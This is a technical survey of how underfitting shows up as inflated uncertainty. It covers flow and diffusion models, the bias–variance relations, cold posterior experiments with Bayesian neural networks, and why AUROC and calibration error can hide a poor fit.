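An average loss can hide large errors in a small region. Suppose the labels in a regression task have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the best possible mean squared error is 0.01. A network fits 98 per cent of the inputs perfectly but misses a wave of height 1 in the other 2 per cent, which adds about 0.5 to the mean squared error there. The overall error is still low, at 0.02, and someone who doesn't know the true noise level could equally attribute it to noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 everywhere.

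For models that generate data, even the best possible loss is usually unknown. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, explain why for diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data, and for the closely related flow models. In one version of training, the network receives a data point mixed with noise and must predict the original. Many originals could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is their average, and the lowest possible loss is the average variance of the originals given the mixture. If the data are +1 and −1 in equal numbers and the mixture is almost pure noise, the best prediction is 0 and its squared error is 1. With almost no noise, the lowest possible error is close to 0, so an error of 0.1 would be poor.

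Xu and colleagues estimated this minimum for several image datasets and found noise levels at which standard models still underfit. They then designed a training schedule based on the gap between the actual loss and the minimum. The schedule improved a common image-quality score by 2 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10. They do not recommend closing the gap completely, because a model that reaches the minimum on its training set may have overfitted.

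### What an underfitted flow model generates

Sharma and colleagues study what happens when a conditional flow model underfits a regression task. To answer for an input $c$, the model draws a random number $x_0$ and moves it in many small steps to a final answer $x_1$, with a network supplying the velocity at each step. In training, the network sees points on the straight path between a random start and a true answer,

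$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and has to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from $c$, $x_t$ and $t$. Running the trained model from many random starts gives a distribution of answers to the same input.

Some models have a single set of weights and no preset noise level. If such a model's answers spread too widely, the cause cannot be a badly shaped posterior or an overestimated noise setting.

The main experiment uses the two-wave target from earlier, $\sin(10c) + \sin(75c)$, this time with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Sharma and colleagues smoothed the learned velocity in three ways:

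- They trained a network for different lengths of time. Every update used fresh examples, so a shortage of data could not cause the misfit.
- They added a penalty on how steeply the velocity changes with $c$, and varied its strength.
- They replaced the network with kernel ridge regression, a classical method for fitting smooth functions, and varied its built-in preference for smoothness.

In all three cases, the average variance of the generated answers fell steadily as the smoothing decreased. The same happened with three other targets: a wave that oscillates faster toward one end, a single bump and a step.

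They then compared the squared bias, which is the squared gap between the model's mean answer and the true mean, with the excess variance, which is the variance of the answers beyond the true noise. Averaged over inputs, the two had a correlation of 0.85 across all these runs. Smoothing raises both quantities, so a high correlation is not surprising when some runs smooth much more than others. In most runs, the excess variance was close to the squared bias or above it, which is more informative because a simple theory predicts it.

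### Why averaging over neighbours adds the squared bias

Suppose two neighbouring inputs have the exact answers +1 and −1, and the model can't tell the inputs apart. For each, it generates +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Its mean answer is 0, which is off by 1 at both inputs, so the squared bias is 1. The variance of its answers is also 1, even though the labels have no noise.

The general argument by Sharma and colleagues has the same structure. Let $g(c)$ be the true mean at input $c$.

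1. A smoothed model's distribution at $c$ is a mixture of the true distributions at neighbouring inputs $c'$, with closer neighbours typically weighted more heavily.
2. The model's mean is therefore the weighted average of $g(c')$ over the neighbours. Call it $\bar g(c)$. The bias is $\bar g(c) - g(c)$.
3. The model's variance is the neighbours' average noise plus $s^2(c)$, the variance of $g(c')$ among the neighbours.
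4. If the weights are symmetric, averaging over all inputs gives
$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[\bar g^2], \qquad \mathbb{E}[(\bar g - g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[g\bar g] + \mathbb{E}[\bar g^2].$$
5. Subtracting the second from the first leaves
$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[(\bar g - g)^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar g\,(g - \bar g)\big] \ge 0.$$

The last expression can't be negative, because this kind of smoothing shrinks every component of the curve by a factor between 0 and 1. So on average, the excess variance is at least as large as the squared bias.

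The excess variance can be much larger than the squared bias. If smoothing shrinks a wave of height 1 to height $m$, the average squared bias is $(1-m)^2/2$ and the average excess variance is $(1-m^2)/2$.

| Height of the learned wave | Squared bias | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

The excess variance equals the squared bias when the model misses the wave completely. Once the model has learned nine-tenths of the wave, the excess variance is 19 times the squared bias, so the spread does not directly measure the error.

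The inequality also holds only on average. Suppose the model can't distinguish ten inputs, of which nine have the answer 0 and one has the answer 1. It gives all ten a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. The average squared bias is also 0.09, but the squared bias for the input with the answer 1 is 0.81, nine times the reported variance.

Step 1 needs justification, because simply averaging the velocities of neighbouring inputs would produce a smoother mean without the extra spread. A flow model avoids this because its network also takes $x_t$ as input, which partly indicates where the path is going. In the example with answers +1 and −1, a path that has drifted upward probably leads to +1, so its velocity comes mostly from the neighbour with that answer. Sharma and colleagues derive the mixture by assuming that the same neighbourhood weights apply all along the path, which they expect to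 be least accurate near the end of the path when the noise is low. On a one-dimensional task, they fitted one shared set of weights to the velocities of trained networks. The match was close over much of the path and worse near the end, but the final distributions looked very similar.

### How the spread compares with other methods

Sharma and colleagues compared the flow model with four standard methods on the same target, with the noise reduced to 0.1. The four were a network that outputs a mean and a variance, an ensemble of five such networks, mean-field variational inference, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and averages many predictions. The researchers stopped training each model when its average squared bias was between 0.45 and 0.50. A model that missed the fast wave entirely would have a bias of 0.5 on this measure, so none of the models had learned much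 of it.

The four standard methods centred their predictions on the smoothed curve. The flow model placed many of its predictions near the crests and troughs of the fast wave. This is expected from the mixture argument, because more of a sine wave's values lie near these extremes than near its middle.

This difference in shape affects coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true answer. A 90 per cent interval should contain it 90 per cent of the time. If we ignore the small label noise, a mixture over the whole fast wave has a central 90 per cent interval of ±0.99 around the slow wave, and the fast wave stays inside it for 90 per cent of inputs. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a 90 per cent interval of ±1.16, which always contains the wave. Its 75 per cent interval is ±0.81, which contains the wave only 60 per cent of the time. So a model can have the right variance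 and still have the wrong coverage. In the experiment, the flow model's coverage stayed close to the stated levels throughout the underfitting phase, while the other four deviated considerably.

The intervals are still systematically wrong. The mixture's 90 per cent interval misses the crests and troughs every time, rather than missing a random tenth of cases.

### When the extra spread is useful

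Sharma and colleagues consider the extra spread useful in practice, because a model that has missed some structure can still give intervals with roughly correct coverage. They tested this on three tasks: predicting how much reward a policy will earn in simulated control problems, predicting how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, and imitating demonstrations of pushing a block. On held-out data, coverage stayed at or slightly above the stated level until the training and validation losses diverged. The intervals were also narrower than those from split conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a single width for all inputs. In the reward tasks, inputs with a larger variance tended to have larger errors, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

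The benefit disappears when the model overfits. Coverage on held-out data then drops, while coverage on the training data stays at or above the stated level, so checking the training inputs would not reveal the problem. Sharma and colleagues used a rule based on the validation loss to mark where underfitting ends, but the minimum improvement it required ranged from 0.01 to 5 per cent across the types of task, so a user with a new task would not know which threshold to choose. Sharma and colleagues also give no formal guarantee of coverage, and their theory describes an idealised smoother instead of a real network in training.

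Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss doesn't prevent underfitting. Sharma and colleagues trained flow models on 128 examples of a target whose fast wave completes about 24 cycles, and the one this rule selected was still smoothing the target. The generated answers alone don't show how much of their spread is real noise and how much comes from underfitting. That takes further information, such as pairs of answers to the same input.

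### Misfit with too little model uncertainty

A wide interval helps a user who looks at total uncertainty notice a poor fit. Someone who looks only at model uncertainty, perhaps to decide where to collect more data, may miss it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that most methods leave bias out of model uncertainty and count it as label noise.

Their main example is a network that outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$ and trains on the Gaussian log loss. Apart from a constant, twice this loss is

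$$\log v(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{v(x)}.$$

For a given mean, this loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the expected squared error, which is

$$v(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(g(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the true noise and $g(x)$ is the true mean. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) identified this flaw in the usual noise estimate. Model uncertainty is the variance of the means across an ensemble. If every network misses the same wave in the same way, their means are nearly the same and the model uncertainty is close to zero.

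Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the labels have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they are very noisy. An ensemble missed the oscillations and reported substantial label noise on the left, but little model uncertainty. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 examples lowered the model uncertainty but did not correct the noise estimate there. They suggest that the missed points look like noise because they lie about equally above and below the learned curve.

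To find out how much predictions actually vary, they trained 200 networks on 20 fresh datasets, with ten random starts for each dataset. The table gives averages for 100 training examples. They reported bias as a plain deviation, which is squared here to match the scale of a variance.

| Method | Model uncertainty (variance) | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 |
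| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 |

The ensemble and dropout rows support the argument, since the squared bias is three or four times the reported model uncertainty. The Laplace row has the opposite problem, because its variance of 4.2 is far too large for a true curve that stays between −1 and 1. Jiménez and colleagues gave the Laplace approximation a noise setting of 2, more than the true noise anywhere in the data, so it probably suffers from posterior underfitting. Their advice to treat estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds is reasonable for the ensemble, but not for the Laplace approximation, whose variance is a hundred times the variance across retrained networks.

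Their real-data test, on the duration of New York taxi trips, gives weaker support. The ensemble overestimated the noise variance by only 0.0004 on average, compared with a total of 0.122, although the excess was larger where the bias was large. They also took their stand-in for the true noise from networks of the same kind, trained on a hundred times as much data. Any misfit that more data does not correct would count as noise in both estimates and cancel out when the two are compared.

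A high noise estimate can also slow the learning that would lower it. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network with the Gaussian log loss on a single sine wave with very little noise. The network had still not fitted the wave after ten million updates, while one trained on plain squared error fitted it in about 100,000. The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. If the error and the predicted standard deviation are both 0.3, the gradient is about 3, but if both are 0.01, it is 100. Training therefore concentrates on inputs the network already fits and neglects the rest. On a dataset for predicting how objects move, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected examples were the most important, because they contained the physical interactions.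 A loss that has stopped falling is therefore poor evidence that the network has fitted everything it could.

Researchers disagree about whether an uncertainty estimate should include bias. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, split an expected loss into bias, model uncertainty and label noise, and show that many standard uncertainty measures correspond to the last two terms. Computing the bias requires the true distribution, so they treat it as an external check on the model rather than a missing part of its uncertainty. Both sides accept that a model cannot work out its own bias without outside information, so the disagreement is largely about what to call uncertainty.

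### A classifier trained too briefly

The same confusion can occur in classification. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout on Two Moons, an artificial dataset in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained for 100 passes through the data at every dataset size, so a network with a tenth of the data got roughly a tenth as many updates. On the small datasets, the boundary between the classes came out too simple, and the networks' estimates of label noise were higher. The number of examples drawn from the same source does not affect how noisy the labels are, so the extra estimated noise came from the misfit. According to de Jong and colleagues, this happens regardless of the formula used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

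This evidence consists of plots for one toy problem, and the effect does not always go in this direction. In their main experiments, de Jong and colleagues gave smaller datasets proportionally more training passes to prevent underfitting. The estimated label noise then usually rose as the dataset grew, perhaps because networks trained many times on the same few pictures become overconfident. A noise estimate that changes with the amount of data is therefore unreliable, but the change alone does not show that the model has underfitted.

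### Errors in the point estimate

If the model is uncertain because it fits the data poorly, its point estimate is wrong at the inputs where uncertainty is high. If the cause is a badly shaped posterior, the point estimate can be right at those inputs, but averaging over other weights makes the prediction worse. Overestimating label noise can also leave a classifier's point estimate intact, because it mainly widens the distribution around that estimate.

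Misfit can't explain why averaging lowered the confidence of the Fashion-MNIST classifier that Miani and colleagues tested, because any structure the network had missed was already missing before the averaging. Misfit is also an unlikely explanation for high uncertainty when a classifier gives almost every correct training label a probability near 1. It is much more plausible for regression and generative models, because people often judge their fit by an average loss without knowing how low that loss could go.

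A model can also underfit and report high uncertainty for a mostly separate reason. The Laplace model that Jiménez and colleagues tested missed the rapid oscillations, but its squared bias was only 0.018, compared with a reported variance of 4.2. Fitting the curve perfectly would have corrected the predictions but left nearly all of that variance unexplained.

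## Whether more accurate inference removes the underfitting

A more accurate sampler should help separate the explanations. Samples from the true posterior should restore the fit if the underfitting comes from the shape of the approximation, but not if it comes from the noise assumption or the prior. Several groups have run versions of this test since 2020, usually by checking whether a cold posterior still outperforms the ordinary one when the sampling is accurate.

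Most of these studies score predictions on test data, so they measure the fit to the training data only indirectly. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proves that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting, but the absence of the effect does not rule out underfitting.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues studied ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a small text network that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their sampler follows the gradient of the training loss on small batches and adds random noise, with less noise at lower temperatures.

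At $T = 1$, the averaged image classifier labelled 88.2 per cent of test images correctly, while a single network with ordinary training reached 92.2 per cent. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the average outperformed both the average at $T = 1$ and the single network. For the film reviews, accuracy at $T = 1$ was about 82 per cent, and the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

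Inaccurate sampling was the first explanation tested for why the image network predicts worse at $T = 1$ than with cold posteriors ($T < 1$). The sampler gives every weight a momentum whose correct distribution is known from theory. For the image network, 98.9 per cent of the momentum checks fell inside the 99 per cent interval. On toy networks with ten units per layer, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at $T = 1$, as expected, because the data came from the model's own prior. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. Nor would sampling more networks, since by extrapolation an infinite ensemble of image networks at $T = 1$ would have a log loss of 0.341, still worse than the cold posteriors.

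Wenzel and colleagues concluded that their sampling was accurate enough and that the prior was a likely cause of the problem. But their results depended heavily on two corrections to the sampler, one that rescales the steps for each layer and one that repeatedly shrinks the step size. Without them, the log loss of the image network at $T = 1$ rose from 0.358 to 0.507, and the review classifier did no better than chance. Passing the momentum checks is also only limited evidence of accurate sampling, since a chain can have correct momenta while exploring only a small part of the posterior.

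The study therefore supports the view that something is wrong with the model, but it does not rule out two other causes. The image experiments used data augmentation, which softens the likelihood, and the results of the review experiments depended heavily on the sampler. The weight decay for the image baseline was also tuned separately, so the four-point gap is not between an average and its own point estimate.

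### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues sampled much more accurately by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the training loss $U(\theta)$. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for simulation errors. Every step uses the gradient over the whole training set. The sampler of Wenzel and colleagues takes less computation, but it omits the accept-or-reject step and estimates gradients from batches, both of which can bias the samples.

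On CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Three chains of 290 samples required more than 60 million passes through the data in total. To check convergence, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, using a ratio that should be close to 1. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains had settled in different parts of weight space but made similar predictions, which matter more here than the weights.

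All methods in their comparison used $T = 1$ where a temperature applied, and none used augmentation. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary training | 83.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% |

The second and last rows are good evidence for the bad-approximation account. With the same architecture, data and prior variance, replacing the mean-field approximation with accurate samples gained three points. However, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also gave less confident predictions than the mean-field method, the ensemble or the single network. The mean-field run was probably so confident because it began at a trained network with narrow Gaussians.

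The single network is a weak baseline because it was trained without data augmentation, which is normally used. A similar network that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, which is higher than the result after 60 million passes without it.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies contradict each other on the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss. Cooling improved only the calibration error, and only slightly. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings at $T = 1$ and got an accuracy of 85.5 per cent and a log loss of 0.35, compared with the reported values of about 81 per cent and 0.45. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the sampler was run. The temperature results are harder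 to compare, because the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs used a prior variance of about 1/40 and Wenzel and colleagues used 1.

No such comparison exists for CIFAR-10, because Izmailov and colleagues ran the long chains only at $T = 1$. They instead tested augmentation with the sampler that needs less compute. They also varied the normalisation layers, which keep signals inside the network at a stable size. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one picture depend on the other pictures in its batch, so the likelihood is not clearly defined, while filter response normalisation avoids this problem.

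| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Log loss, $T=1$ | Log loss, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Yes | Filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| No | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No | Filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps in both rows with augmentation and hurts in both rows without it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation".

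The table also supports a narrower reading, in which the effect disappears mainly because the cold posterior gets worse. Removing augmentation lowered accuracy by about one point or less at $T = 1$, but by six to nine points at $T = 0.1$. A cold posterior stays close to individual well-fitted networks, which generalise poorly when trained on only one version of each picture. The ordinary posterior may still fit its training data less closely than those networks do, but without augmentation the looser fit is an advantage on the test set.

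Wenzel and colleagues had also tried removing augmentation, while using filter response normalisation, and found a milder result. Accuracy was 87.1 per cent at $T = 1$ and 87.8 per cent at $T \approx 0.02$, with log losses of 0.392 and 0.393. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Both groups found that the large benefit of cooling disappears without augmentation, but they disagree about whether cooling still helps a little or does harm. Their accuracies at $T = 1$ also differ by almost three points, even though they used the same sampler.

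### A Gaussian process that still benefits from cooling

Adlam and colleagues found a cold posterior effect in a Gaussian process, a model that has no weights to sample. The distribution over a randomly initialised network's functions approaches a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider. The researchers used the process that corresponds to a network with two hidden layers, added a softmax likelihood, and trained the model on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log likelihood on 10,000 test images.

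This model rules out several possible causes of the underfitting. It has no correlations between weights for an approximation to lose, and no curved surface of equivalent networks for it to miss. The likelihood has one factor for each original picture, so augmentation can't soften it. The posterior over the scores has a single peak, because the logs of the softmax likelihood and the Gaussian prior are both concave. If the sampling was accurate, the remaining possible causes are the prior and the assumed label noise.

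The accuracy of the sampling is hard to judge. Adlam and colleagues used elliptical slice sampling, which draws a new function from the prior and looks for an acceptable point on an ellipse through that function and the current one. The method has no step size to tune, but when the data are very informative it accepts only tiny moves along the ellipse. Here it had to explore 450,000 scores, ten for each training picture, and Adlam and colleagues report no convergence checks. A chain that moved too slowly might well favour low temperatures for reasons unrelated to the model.

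The experiment also can't separate label noise from other faults in the prior. Cooling a Gaussian process both sharpens the likelihood and shrinks the scale of its functions, so it could be compensating for a badly chosen scale. An infinitely wide network also differs from the networks Izmailov and colleagues sampled. Wenzel and colleagues found that the best temperature fell as they made plain networks wider or deeper, so width might explain part of the disagreement. But their CIFAR-10 experiments used augmentation, which could also have caused that trend.

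I give this result less weight than those from the long chains, because those chains were checked for convergence. It is still a counterexample to the claim that augmentation is always responsible.

### Better likelihoods and smaller datasets

Two further experiments change the model or the data but keep the same sampler. The first concerns data augmentation. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a picture and 0.4 on its mirror image. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, which is a valid likelihood for a label shared by both versions. Ordinary training averages the log probabilities instead, which is equivalent to using a probability of 0.6. Wenzel and colleagues show that this value can never exceed the average probability, so ordinary training optimises a lower bound on a valid likelihood. Nabarro and colleagues used the valid likelihood and found that cooling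 still helped. This is evidence against an invalid likelihood being the only reason cooling helps, but the prior, the assumed label noise and sampling errors could each account for the remaining benefit.

In the second experiment, Noci and colleagues shrank the training set and cooling helped more, which points to the prior. They also found that curation, augmentation and the prior could each produce the cold posterior effect alone, so the effect probably has no single universal cause. We can't tell from the second experiment what is wrong with the prior, because a prior over weights determines both how much label noise the model assumes and which functions have high prior probability.

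A prior can have one of those faults without the other. When Wenzel and colleagues drew image networks from their prior, each tended to put nearly all its probability on the same few classes for every picture in CIFAR-10. Such a network's confidence implies little label noise, but the network is a poor guess about how pictures relate to classes.

Their own experiment on dataset size, which compared the average at $T = 1$ with a point estimate from the same posterior, gave mixed results. On the film reviews, the average deteriorated faster as the data shrank, which again suggests that the prior is partly responsible. On CIFAR-10, the average held up well, while the point estimate's log loss increased greatly. Changing the prior has also had inconsistent effects. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites earlier work in which priors informed by data seemed to weaken the cold posterior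 effect in smaller models and strengthen it in larger ones.

### Sampling in 2026

Sampling takes much less compute than it did with the long chains of 2021. In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that it now takes about as long as ordinary training once each chain has a good starting point. They regard the cold posterior effect as largely settled, and attribute much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification "rather than a flawed target distribution". That distinction is hard to maintain because the likelihood is part of what defines the posterior. If the likelihood assumes the wrong amount of label noise, the target distribution is flawed.

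The reported results are encouraging. On CIFAR-10, sampling an 11-million-weight network gave an average log predictive density of −0.26, against −0.30 for an ensemble (higher is better). For a partly sampled Llama 3 language model, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. Better detection with a worse fit is consistent with averaging causing some underfitting, but this one result isn't enough to establish that.

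Their main comparison has no separate measure of fit to the training data. Such a measure would be hard to interpret, because modern samplers often start their chains at a trained network and explore nearby, so their samples may fit the data well even if most of the posterior fits less well. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence in large networks with realistic amounts of computation.

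In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew far more samples from much smaller networks. They collected 10 million samples from 10,000 chains for one regression task, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections. In networks with more units than the task needs, the distribution of many individual weights looked almost the same as the prior.

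One might take this to mean that the network has ignored the data, as wide mean-field networks can. Kobialka and colleagues use a simple model to show why that doesn't follow:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x.$$

Suppose the data fix the slope at $\beta$. By symmetry, every weight still has a mean of zero, and its variance is almost exactly the prior variance. The data's effect appears in the covariance between the two weights of each pair, which is $\beta/M$. With 1,000 pairs and a slope of 1, each covariance is only 0.001, but they sum to the correct slope. A mean-field approximation with the same individual distributions would set every covariance to zero, so its average slope would be zero.

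This is the same pattern as in the earlier example with 1,000 weights, and it supports the bad-approximation account. Accurate samples can preserve the fit even when almost every weight, viewed alone, appears unaffected by the data. In their larger networks, Kobialka and colleagues found intricate correlations between the sampled weights and no sign that the networks had failed to learn from the data.

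The theory covers only regions where the networks already fit well, so it cannot show whether the true posterior underfits. The log predictive density on test data levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, which suggests that more sampling would change the predictions little. But this doesn't show how well the averaged predictions fit the training set compared with the point estimate.

### What survives accurate sampling

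Even perfect samples fit the training data less closely than the point estimate does. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian and the data firmly constrain $k$ directions. A typical sample misses the peak by about one standard deviation in each of them, which raises the total training loss, on average, by

$$\frac{kT}{2}.$$

With 10,000 such directions, 40,960 training pictures and $T = 1$, the increase is about 0.12 per picture. If the point estimate gives a label a probability close to 1, a typical sample gives it about 0.89, or about 0.99 at $T = 0.1$. Averaging the samples' probabilities recovers a little of this lost probability, but better sampling can't recover the rest, because the drop is a property of the posterior itself. Whether the drop is a fault depends on how noisy the labels really are.

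Izmailov and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their long chains, whose individual networks have a higher training loss than networks from ordinary training. Averaging more than made up for this on clean test images, but not on corrupted ones. When heavy noise was added to handwritten digits, a single network from ordinary training classified nearly 60 per cent of them correctly, compared with around 20 per cent for an individual sample at $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.001$ closed the gap. Cold posteriors can therefore still help without data augmentation when the test data differ from the training data.

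More accurate inference recovers much of the lost accuracy, at least for networks of ordinary width trained without data augmentation, but some loss of confidence remains. In those networks, accurate samples at $T = 1$ give better accuracy than both mean-field inference and a single trained network. On CIFAR-10, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average had the best accuracy in the comparison, but it was still right more often than its confidence implied. This was measured on test images, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence on the training set.

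The evidence is more direct for networks trained with data augmentation. The networks that Marek and colleagues sampled at $T = 1$ had low confidence on their own training images, and individual samples classified only 88 per cent of those images correctly. Changing the prior raised that figure to 99 per cent at the same temperature, so the shortfall came largely from the model rather than the sampler. More accurate inference is least likely to remove this underfitting when augmentation softens the likelihood, when the labels are cleaner than the model assumes, or when there is too little data to outweigh a poor prior.

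## Why common scores do not reveal underfitting

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty estimate by its AUROC, calibration error and log loss on test data. None of these scores compares the averaged prediction with the point estimate on the training inputs, so none measures underfitting directly, and each can improve when the fit gets worse.

### AUROC ignores the size of the uncertainty

AUROC depends only on how a measure of uncertainty ranks the inputs. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a raw score of 3 on familiar pictures, which is a confidence of 95 per cent. Across weights drawn from the posterior, the score has a variance of 0.2 on familiar pictures and 0.4 on unfamiliar ones. Averaging the predictions over these weights leaves the confidence on familiar pictures at about 95 per cent. If every variance is 100 times larger, that confidence falls to about 73 per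 cent. Ranking by variance gives an AUROC of 1 in both cases, because the unfamiliar pictures still have the larger variance. Adding the same variance to every input would not change the AUROC either.

The Fashion-MNIST results of Miani and colleagues show that how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs can differ greatly from how well it fits the data. In the table, the gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative gap means underconfidence. The last column shows how well each method recognises handwritten digits as unfamiliar.

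| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 89.7% | 93.8% | +4.1 | 0.325 | 0.714 |
| Projected posterior | 89.7% | 93.7% | +4.0 | 0.325 | 0.861 |
| Loss-projected posterior | 87.1% | 74.4% | −12.7 | 1.529 | 0.914 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 85.5% | 73.5% | −12.0 | 0.922 | 0.726 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.6% | 93.1% | +3.5 | 0.339 | 0.768 |
| SWAG | 89.8% | 93.1% | +3.3 | 0.327 | 0.685 |

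The loss-projected posterior, which holds each training example's loss fixed only to first order, is the best detector in the table. But it is less accurate than the point estimate, and its log loss is almost five times as high. A retailer who chose a method by AUROC would pick it over the projected posterior, which detects digits fairly well and leaves the predictions unchanged. The retailer's model would then have an average confidence below 80 per cent, the threshold for sending a photograph to an employee.

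AUROC can also stay high when a model underfits. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the loss-projected posterior lowered accuracy from 97.7 to 94.9 per cent and raised log loss from 0.080 to 1.225. Its AUROC changed little, rising from 0.846 to 0.856 for Japanese characters and falling from 0.924 to 0.899 for clothes.

The comparison with the point estimate is also uneven, because Miani and colleagues ranked pictures by the largest class probability for the point estimate but by the variance of the raw scores for the posteriors. Some of the gain could come from this change of measure. The diagonal posterior also uses the variance and reaches only 0.726, so the change is not enough to produce the gain on its own.

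A useful control would be a Gaussian centred on the point estimate with the same width in every direction, which ignores how the training data constrain the weights. In the linearised network, its variance at an input depends only on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights there. If the network is more sensitive on unfamiliar pictures, this posterior would detect them well while badly disturbing the training predictions. The benchmark does not include this control, so we can't tell how much of the detection depends on having the right constraints.

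### Errors that cancel in the calibration error

To compute the calibration error, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. One then averages these differences, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin.

Suppose a model assigns 80 per cent confidence to every input. Half the inputs are clear and half are hard, and the model is right on 95 per cent of the clear ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, so its calibration error is zero. Yet it is 15 points underconfident on the clear inputs, where it fits well, and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones.

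Now suppose these predictions come from averaging over a posterior, and the point estimate has the same accuracy but has 95 per cent confidence on every input. The table gives the scores for a two-class task. The last row is for a model that distinguishes clear inputs from hard ones.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Log loss, clear inputs | Log loss, hard inputs | Log loss, all inputs |
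|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% everywhere (point estimate) | 0.15 | 0.199 | 1.082 | 0.640 |
| 80% everywhere (average) | 0 | 0.292 | 0.708 | 0.500 |
| 95% on clear, 65% on hard | 0 | 0.199 | 0.647 | 0.423 |

The point estimate was perfectly calibrated on the clear inputs, and averaging made those predictions worse. Both overall scores still improved because averaging also reduced overconfidence on the hard inputs. Detecting the harm means scoring the two groups separately, which requires knowing which inputs are clear.

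The calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On Fashion-MNIST, the point estimate is overconfident and diagonal Laplace is underconfident, which suggests different faults with different remedies. The signed gap shows the direction of the error and can be calculated from just the average confidence and the accuracy. But because it averages over all inputs, it would also be zero for the model that has 80 per cent confidence on every input.

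Signed gaps also help to check published calibration errors. Whatever bins one uses, the calibration error must satisfy

$$|\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \;\le\; \text{calibration error} \;\le\; (1-\text{confidence}) + (1-\text{accuracy}),$$

where confidence and accuracy are averages over all predictions. The lower limit holds because gaps can cancel across bins but never add up to more than their absolute sizes. The upper limit holds because confidence and accuracy can each fall short of 1, and the gap in a bin can't exceed the sum of the two shortfalls.

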